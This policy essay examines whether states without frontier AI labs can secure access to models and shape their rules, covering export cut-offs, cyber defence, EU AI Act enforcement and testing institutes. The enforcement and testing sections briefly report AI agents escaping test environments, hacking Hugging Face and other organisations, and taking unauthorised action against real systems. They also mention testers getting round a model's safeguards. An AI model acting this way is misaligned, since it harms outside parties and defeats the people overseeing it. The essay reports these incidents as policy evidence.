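They call fast progress with a large premium "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, huge amounts of compute bring large gains, the leading labs find ways to block distillation and protect their methods, and export controls preserve the American lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese models then grows rapidly, and the US government restricts access to the best systems. Allies might negotiate tiers of access, mainly for their government agencies, but ordinary companies and citizens abroad would have none.

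Of the other three scenarios, "Tiered Access" presumably combines a large premium with slow progress. Some countries would still have better models than others, but those left out would have years to adjust. "Transform or Die" fits fast progress with a small premium, where nearly everyone can get powerful AI and the danger is reorganising too slowly. "Adopt for Advantage" seems to describe slow progress with a small premium, where good models are cheap and similar, and a country's gains depend on how well it uses them.

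The premium affects both the likelihood of a cut-off and the damage it would do. Washington gains little by withholding a model if foreigners can download one nearly as good, and it gains a lot if they can't. If the likelihood rises in proportion to the premium, doubling the premium doubles both the chance of a cut-off and the damage from it, so the expected loss quadruples. Speed and premium are also linked, as the authors acknowledge, because progress that depends on enormous compute tends to favour whoever has the most. Chokepoint World may therefore be more likely than if the two were independent.

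What happened in June only partly fits this reasoning. If Anthropic's tests were right, officials withheld an ability that foreigners could already get from other models, including a Chinese one. A government acts on the advantage it believes its models have, so countries can lose access even when a substitute is available, though they then lose little.

Progress is certainly fast at present, but how much more the best models are worth than others is disputed. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht argues that countries with their own frontier AI will keep extending their lead once economies depend on it. Cloutier and colleagues, who think more highly of open models, report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice what OpenAI's developer interface handled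 at the end of March. The two figures are months apart and a token can be worth a lot or nothing, but customers are clearly getting a great deal done without the best models. Both sides may be right about different kinds of work.

### Where second best is not good enough

If a tax office uses a model to translate letters, losing access to the best model does very little harm as long as the next-best one translates well enough. The same is true of summarising meetings, checking invoices or answering routine questions from the public. Programming and legal research are less clear, because a weaker model makes more mistakes, and the loss is mostly the staff time needed to find them.

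In cyber security, a model's value depends on which models the other side has. The advantage of frontier models also seems especially large there, judging by Kimi K3's failures in the British and American hacking tests. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about two months.

The timing of access matters as much as quality. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards, which might put such tools in the hands of attackers everywhere. On that estimate, organisations that joined in early April had 8 to 14 months to repair their systems first, and those that joined in June had 6 to 12. Organisations that never join will get a comparable model only when attackers do, with all their repairs still to do.

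Their position is somewhat better in practice. Much critical software is shared, so when an American company fixes a flaw, a hospital in Lyon that uses the same product gets the fix with its next update. Many of the newer Glasswing partners supply such software. But nobody abroad will examine a program that a French ministry wrote for itself. Anthropic also says that models now find flaws faster than organisations can verify and repair them. A government can hire engineers for that work without anyone's permission, though a strong model would help them too. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier crises that middle powers cope better together. One way to cooperate would be for those with access to the models to examine software that all of them use.

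The risk also depends on who the attackers are. An American ally cut off from US models would be weaker than the United States, but the United States is unlikely to attack its power grid. Most criminals are limited to models they can download and to what commercial models will do for them. The ally faces a greater threat from a hostile intelligence service that has a better model than the ally does, and from criminals once models as good as Mythos are freely available.

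Ordinary models are good enough for many military uses, such as planning maintenance or translating documents, and many drones have to run a small model on board because an enemy can jam their link. Frontier models matter more for cyber operations and the rapid analysis of intelligence, where being slower than the opponent may mean losing. A foreign government has the strongest reason to withhold a model during a serious disagreement over how its customer means to use force, which is when the customer needs it. The average yearly risk of a cutoff therefore understates the danger. Denmark had an obvious reason to consider this when the United States threatened to annex Greenland.

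### Adopting AI or building it

The British defence think tank RUSI argues that middle powers should concentrate on using AI rather than worry about building artificial general intelligence. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, on Wired-Gov, says countries such as Britain and Canada lack the scale to keep pace with the United States and China but can use narrower systems on farms, in shipyards and in health care. It adds that people will trust these systems only if they are safe. Leicht and Ball take much the same view of frontier AI, and Brookings adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

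Falling prices strengthen this case. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million this year would cost about $77,000 next year. OpenAI, for example, describes its GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Training a new frontier model keeps getting more expensive, so the gap between the cost of adopting a model and the cost of building one widens each year.

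But the estimate applies to a fixed level of performance. The newest models remain expensive, and a company whose competitors use them may not be satisfied with last year's performance at a thirteenth of the price. A country that loses access also needs its own computers, or a foreign cloud provider willing to serve it, to run the cheaper models.

Building a lab is poor value as insurance against losing foreign models. The invented country in the earlier example gains $10 billion a year from American models and would gain $8 billion from Chinese ones, a difference of $2 billion. An 18-day cut-off of all American models would therefore cost it about $100 million, plus the trouble of switching. If it faced a 10 percent chance each year of losing them for a whole year, the average loss would be $200 million a year. The one-gigawatt lab described earlier would cost $10.5 billion a year. It would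 be worth that as insurance against the same risk only if its model were as good as the American ones and the gap between those and the next best were worth $105 billion a year. Any revenue from customers would lower that figure.

Averages of this kind leave out the cases that worry governments most, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals. Adopting AI makes these cases worse because every port or clinic that relies on it gives attackers another system to break into, and the restricted models would do the most to protect that system. A country that followed RUSI's advice without securing its software could have more to lose from an attack and no better defences.

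A mediocre national model would not protect it either. If the model trailed the frontier by a year, attackers could already download something better. Only a lab close to the frontier would help, and Leicht thinks middle powers should jointly build their own frontier models. Some European experts also want massive joint investment, while others think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. For cyber defence over the next year or two, the second group has the stronger case, because a joint lab would start too late. A joint lab could still be worth having in the 2030s if its members expect the premium to stay large and Washington to ration access.

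### Allies, second suppliers and local data centres

Close alignment with Washington probably makes a long cut-off less likely. The countries known to have gained access to Mythos Preview on 2 June were all friendly to the United States, and any scheme for trusted partners would also favour such countries. But the June order still applied to them. Britain could not get an exemption even though its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. Alignment also does not improve the next-best model, which a state would fall back on in a cut-off.

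A second supplier reduces the loss as long as users can switch to it. Brookings recommends software that can move between models and clouds, with open-weight models as a fallback. This costs money even when the main supplier is available, because staff have to test and maintain the backup.

Hedging may also make a cut-off more likely. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American declaration on AI. The draft said that signing the Pax Silica agreement on supply chains was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The main target appears to be a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, though the wording could also cover a project among middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter. A state can avoid most of this risk by keeping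 downloaded models in reserve, since it can do so without joining any initiative.

Data centres at home help most if they run open-weight models, since these keep working when a foreign supplier cuts off access. They protect users of closed models much less. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so it would also have covered their use of a copy of Fable 5 running in Frankfurt. Access to new chips remains a weakness in either case. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans to train models for robots and industry on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly buy and store such chips, which would help them withstand a cutoff for longer but would not give them the next generation.

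The research group Forethought hopes that local data centres can make a cut-off less likely. It proposes that middle powers build them with frontier companies in exchange for guaranteed access, use their models widely, and buy shares in the companies. A company with valuable sites and customers abroad would lose more by cutting them off and would be better placed to resist its own government. Anthropic had reasons to resist in June, but it complied within hours. The better hope is that Washington would hesitate to damage companies so dependent on foreign business. That would take a large amount of foreign business, which the EU as a whole might provide but Portugal alone would not.

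The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this kind of bargain. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026), she writes that Europe would be offering American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to beg for access, and that integration with their labs would lead to further capture. Her objection is strongest where a country gives up industrial data and skills it could not get back, because it would lose more if it were later cut off and would have less to bargain with. It is weaker where the customer can leave the contract and already has a tested substitute installed.

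## Must states without a frontier lab follow rules made by others?

A state can make binding rules for AI developers without having a frontier lab. The EU has done so, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine foreign developers and keep their models off its market. The sixth step of the argument, that whoever builds the technology sets its terms, is therefore wrong as a general claim. It is much closer to true of decisions that companies make themselves, such as what a model will refuse to do. It may also prove true of the EU's law, because the Commission has not tried to enforce a requirement that an American developer would find very costly.

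### Laws, company decisions and shared methods

Three kinds of rule apply to frontier models, each set by different people. Laws require developers to do things such as report accidents. Developers set their own rules on what goes into the training data, which tests a model must pass and who may use it. Shared standards and evaluation methods define how to measure whether a model is dangerous, but they bind nobody until a law, contract or company policy requires them.

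| Kind of rule | Who sets it now | What a state without a lab can do |
|---|---|---|
| Laws binding developers | The EU, South Korea, China and California | Pass its own, if developers want its market enough to comply |
| Decisions on training, testing and release | A few companies, under some pressure from governments | Bargain as a customer, or alter an open-weight model |
| Standards and evaluation methods | Companies, government institutes and independent testers | Build expertise and offer methods that others adopt |

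A country can be a rule-maker for one kind of rule and a rule-taker for another. For example, a French hospital that uses Claude is subject to both an EU law that French ministers helped negotiate and an Anthropic usage policy that French ministers had no vote on.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on laws outside the United States and China. In June and July 2026, they searched statutes, official guidance, strategies and bills in the EU and nineteen countries and territories. They looked for provisions on general-purpose models in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a complete search found no such provision, they recorded that as a finding.

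The search produced 382 provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions are active in at least three areas, or fifteen if EU law is not counted for Germany. But only 85 provisions (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

Binding law is especially rare on evaluation. Of 136 provisions about testing models or checking claims about them, six are binding, and 90 let an organisation assess itself. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office can make a company act on the results.

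According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. However, its detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as a binding evaluation duty that applies to developers. South Korea is also the only jurisdiction in the sample besides the EU with economy-wide, binding duties on developers to assess and manage risks.

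These results support much of the two-player argument. Most of the twenty have published guidance and strategies but have not regulated the companies that build models. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with demanding duties for developers, but none has passed, and Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years. None of Britain's twelve binding provisions puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

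But the figures show what states have done, which may be less than they could do. Some governments may prefer guidance because they want AI companies to invest. Canada, for example, prefers sector-by-sector rules because it prioritises commercialisation, according to an expert interviewed for the study. The study also leaves out the United States and China, so it can't show that hosting a frontier lab leads to more binding law.

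States without frontier labs have also written many rules about how AI is used. The study counts 90 prohibitions on particular uses of AI and 24 on what a system is able to do. About half of the 90 are in binding law. Brazil and the Emirates needed no permission from Washington or a lab to set their rules. Brazil's electoral court regulates the people who distribute AI-generated campaign material, and a bank in the Emirates that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence.

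The EU's high score calls for some caution because the researchers based their categories partly on the EU's own AI Act. They also excluded defence and recorded what legal texts require, not whether anyone complies. Legal force can be a poor guide to influence. Japan has no binding provisions in the sample, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A Japanese procurement guideline requires companies that supply generative AI to the government to pass tests before release and again after a major update.

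### What the EU requires of developers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

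The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can contest this and the Commission can designate other models. California's threshold is 10^26. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max are above the EU's threshold but below California's, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro is just below the EU's. South Korea's threshold is also 10^26, but a model must also be state-of-the-art and meet a test of severity. GPT-5 would therefore be subject to the EU's heavier duties but not South Korea's.

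The Act gives little detail on how to carry out the tests. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

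These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate companies, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Its powers apply wherever the developer is based. According to Stan (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model before its European release and keep it off the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

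A company that kept up Anthropic's third-quarter sales for a year would have revenue of $68 billion and face a maximum fine of about $2 billion, or eleven days of sales. A fast-growing lab might accept that as a cost of doing business. Losing all its European customers would cost far more, so the power to keep a model off the market is the more serious threat.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. High-risk uses include hiring and many medical devices. The delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual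 abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and this ban has been in force since 2 December 2026.

### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their heavier duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients.

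Two incidents earlier in the summer gave the office a harder case. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should get their "house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, says that making this threat in connection with specific incidents is new.

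*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents both companies had provided voluntarily were insufficient. The first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

It is unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support applying the Act, since they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, but they don't bind courts. If the lawyers are right, the EU can ask for evidence about a finished model but has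 little say over how a lab handles a dangerous one before release.

The AI Office is also small for its task. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes an enforcement team of 38. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Anthropic alone probably has two or three thousand employees. The Commission can hire outside testers, and it has a contract with METR, an American evaluation group, to help assess whether developers could lose control of their models.

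So far the Commission has obtained documents and asked for more, and no fine or withdrawal has been reported. Developers take the Commission seriously enough to answer, but answering a letter is easy, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if the Commission ordered them to change a model.

### Do European rules spread abroad?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In *Digital Empires* (2023), she describes three regulatory powers. The United States leaves technology mostly to markets, China uses regulation to strengthen the state, and the EU puts citizens' rights first. In her account, the EU's power comes from its large, rich market and capable regulators, so it can compete as a regulator without a frontier lab.

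EU rules can spread in two ways. Other governments may copy them (the de jure effect), or companies may follow them worldwide because that is easier than running separate versions of a product (the de facto effect). Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* made this distinction before the Act passed and predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

Few countries have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the main imitator and finds similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. In Chile, academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed a bill closely modelled on the Act. The EU's category of general-purpose models has spread even less than the rest of the law. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had adopted it by name. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*,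 Crum (2025) thinks the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different rules and learn from one another.

Copying matters less for frontier models because a handful of companies build them. If those companies follow the EU's rules everywhere, people in Kenya get some of the benefit whatever Kenya's parliament does. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought this de facto effect was especially likely among large American companies with high-risk systems. Nobody can test that forecast yet because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

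The dispute now is over whether developers can limit their compliance to Europe. J. Christoph argued in April 2026 that they often can. To comply with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to Europeans. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU might require changes to the model itself. M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African research group, argues that signatories will follow the Code worldwide because its safety measures all apply to the model, and customising the model for each market would be expensive.

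Iradukunda's argument is stronger on testing and security. A lab that discovers a dangerous ability while preparing for a European release will also know about it when deciding on an American release, and protecting the weights from theft protects them for every customer. Christoph's argument is stronger on reports and disclosures, which a company can easily withhold elsewhere. Some safeguards fall in between, because a company can switch off a filter that runs alongside a model for one country and leave it on for another.

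A company can also delay releasing a product in Europe or not release it there at all. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. When a company does this, the European rule doesn't spread to other markets, and Europeans go without the product. Withholding a model is easier for a company that gives its models away than for one that makes its money by selling access to them.

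Even where companies follow the Code worldwide, the EU may be only partly responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own frameworks for testing dangerous abilities in 2023, before the Act became law, and the Code draws on existing company practice. A legal duty still makes it harder for a company to drop such tests when they become inconvenient, but this effect will be hard to see until a company wants to drop them.

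### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers cannot use domestic law to constrain frontier development in the United States or China. He accepts that the EU formally regulates only who may enter its market. But a rule that makes a company change how it trains its models before it can enter a vital market in effect regulates development, and he thinks supporters of the Brussels effect wanted this.

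Leicht thinks market pressure of this kind works best the first time, when officials can settle the details before politicians notice, as they did with the GDPR. AI is now a major political issue, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules that burden its technology companies. If a European requirement became too annoying, a developer could ask the American government to help it escape, and Europeans would have to worry about retaliation. Leicht doubts that a Democratic administration would be much more welcoming.

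Leicht is less dismissive of the EU's rules for general-purpose models than of the rest of the Act. He calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective way to implement them. But he is unsure whether the resulting transparency goes far enough beyond what California already requires to justify the effort. He also thinks the campaign for such rules has backfired by letting American opponents present AI safety as a European import. He would rather middle powers used their limited influence to defend themselves against misuse and protect their economies.

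The think tank CEPS (2026) argues that Europe needs no new law because the Act's systemic-risk provisions already cover foreign developers who place a model on the European market. This answers the legal question but not Leicht's political question of whether the Commission would enforce these provisions against an American company that refused to comply.

Experience with other digital laws suggests that the European Commission would sometimes enforce its AI rules under American pressure. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's company X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, despite American objections. Later that month, Washington barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. The Commission opened a new investigation into X in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. Leicht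 was right to expect retaliation, but it did not stop enforcement. However, the fine was small and did not force X to change how it develops AI.

An American company in trouble with the EU also can't always count on the US government for support. In autumn 2026, for example, Anthropic was fighting it in court. American officials might still defend Anthropic on principle, since they dislike foreign control over any American company, but they would have less reason to start a trade dispute on its behalf.

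Considering what the Commission is demanding narrows the disagreement. A developer will comply with a European rule if doing so costs less than giving up its European profits. Most labs would therefore provide documents, allow outside tests or report incidents. They would be far more likely to refuse to stop training a new class of model, because complying would mean giving up their position in every market to keep one. On present evidence, the EU can probably make frontier development more transparent and somewhat more careful, but Leicht is probably right that it cannot stop development or set its direction.

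Leicht is even more sceptical of international agreements, such as the 2025 call for "red lines", or things that AI must never do. He sees no way for the UN to impose them on an unwilling major power. The middle powers have written few such limits into their own laws. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition concerning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking abilities. National security law, which their study excluded, may contain others.

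Their results also suggest that most middle powers already act as Leicht advises. The great majority of the provisions concern the use of AI in banks, courts, public offices and online platforms, not the development of models. This may reflect weakness, or it may be a sensible division of labour, since governments know their own banks better than they know foreign AI labs.

### Influence through testing

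Britain has no law on frontier development, but its AI Security Institute tests the leading models before and after release. The institute checks whether a model can help with hacking or weapons, tries to get past its safeguards, and measures how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Of the sets of provisions in the Schwab study, only the institute's and the EU's Code include this last kind of test. Companies choose which models to submit, and the institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release.

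The institute has still changed what developers do. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found a way around its safeguards that worked for many kinds of harmful request, and that it had restructured the safeguards in response. Britain had some of this influence because its testers could help find a flaw that Anthropic's own staff had missed. But Anthropic wanted to know about the flaw, and it is less clear what would happen if the institute found a problem that the company preferred not to fix.

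The work also gives the institute first-hand knowledge of the risks. In ten evaluation runs, the institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people, and it published an account of them in August 2026. Other governments can learn from such reports when they write their own laws. Testers in other countries, such as Japan, can also use British methods without the British government's permission.

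On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham tried to use this standing to seek an international agreement. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering disclosure of risks and independent checks. The compact is so far only a proposal, and it would have little effect on frontier labs unless the American and Chinese governments accepted it.

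### Certifying what rivals cannot verify

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that middle powers can gain influence from the rivalry between the two leaders. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and commercial secrecy makes a developer's claims even harder to check. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and required disclosures, much as they approve medicines through trials without always knowing why a medicine works. This gives whoever runs the audits some power over what counts as safe.

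The United States and China have little reason to believe each other's claims about their models. Tran argues that a technically able state trusted by both could certify such claims and translate between different sets of rules. Tran draws on case studies of South Korea, Singapore and India. These states can delay commitments while the rules are unsettled, align with one power on some matters but not others, or help rival systems agree on common norms. Chatham House similarly lists the ability to shape standards and govern access among the sources of a middle power's influence.

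There is a precedent in arms control, where Sweden, a middle power, had a lasting influence on how the world checks for nuclear tests but much less on whether the leading powers accept a binding ban. In 1976 it proposed an international group of scientists to study how to detect underground tests from seismic records. Their work became a basis for the monitoring network of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. The network has detected every North Korean test, but the treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

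Compliance with AI rules would be harder to verify. A seismometer in Sweden can detect an explosion in another country, but an auditor needs access to the model, its training records or the data centre, which the developer or its government can refuse. Researchers are working on ways to prove how much compute a training run used without revealing the model. These could reduce the access an auditor needs, but the auditor would still need consent.

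Trust is another obstacle to certifying frontier models for both the United States and China, a possible role that no state has yet taken up. Britain has the strongest testing institute among the middle powers, but Beijing would hardly regard a close American ally as neutral. South Korea depends on American protection and on American permission for much of its chip trade. Singapore is a more plausible broker because it has no frontier lab to protect, trades heavily with both countries, and already publishes a testing toolkit called AI Verify.

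### What do Washington and Beijing require?

American federal law gives other states few rules to take, because it contains very few for frontier developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results for the largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration set up a review in June 2026, but it is voluntary. The US government has also used export controls and private requests to delay or restrict particular models, but these measures affect who gets a model, not how a company must build it.

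Congress may fill some of the gap. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year would cost up to $91 million, far less than the EU's maximum for a large lab.

California has gone further than the federal government. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, release transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. These duties resemble some of the EU's, but the California law mostly requires disclosure, while the EU can also order companies to reduce a risk.

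| | Home of a frontier lab? | Binding safety duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents |
| South Korea | No | Assess and manage risks of the largest models |
| California | Yes | Publish safety plans, report incidents |
| US federal government | Yes | Few, and no general law |
| China | Yes | File algorithms and pass security assessments for public services |

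The places with the most developers therefore don't always have the strictest laws, which counts against the claim that states that build frontier AI make the rules for everyone else. A defender could answer that the US government doesn't need to legislate because American companies' choices already suit it and it can intervene when they don't. But the government's long dispute with Anthropic over military use makes that hard to maintain.

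China's government imposes binding rules on its developers. Companies must file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. Much of this regulation concerns political content. The rules on generative AI do not apply to services that are unavailable to the public in mainland China, so a company in Jakarta that runs the Chinese model Kimi on its own computers does not have to file anything in Beijing.

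Some of Beijing's requirements may still be built into Chinese models. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, even when foreigners ran it themselves. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove many of these refusals and published the result. A government that can hire a few good engineers could do the same with a Chinese open-weight model, but it would have to ask an American company to change the rules in a closed one.
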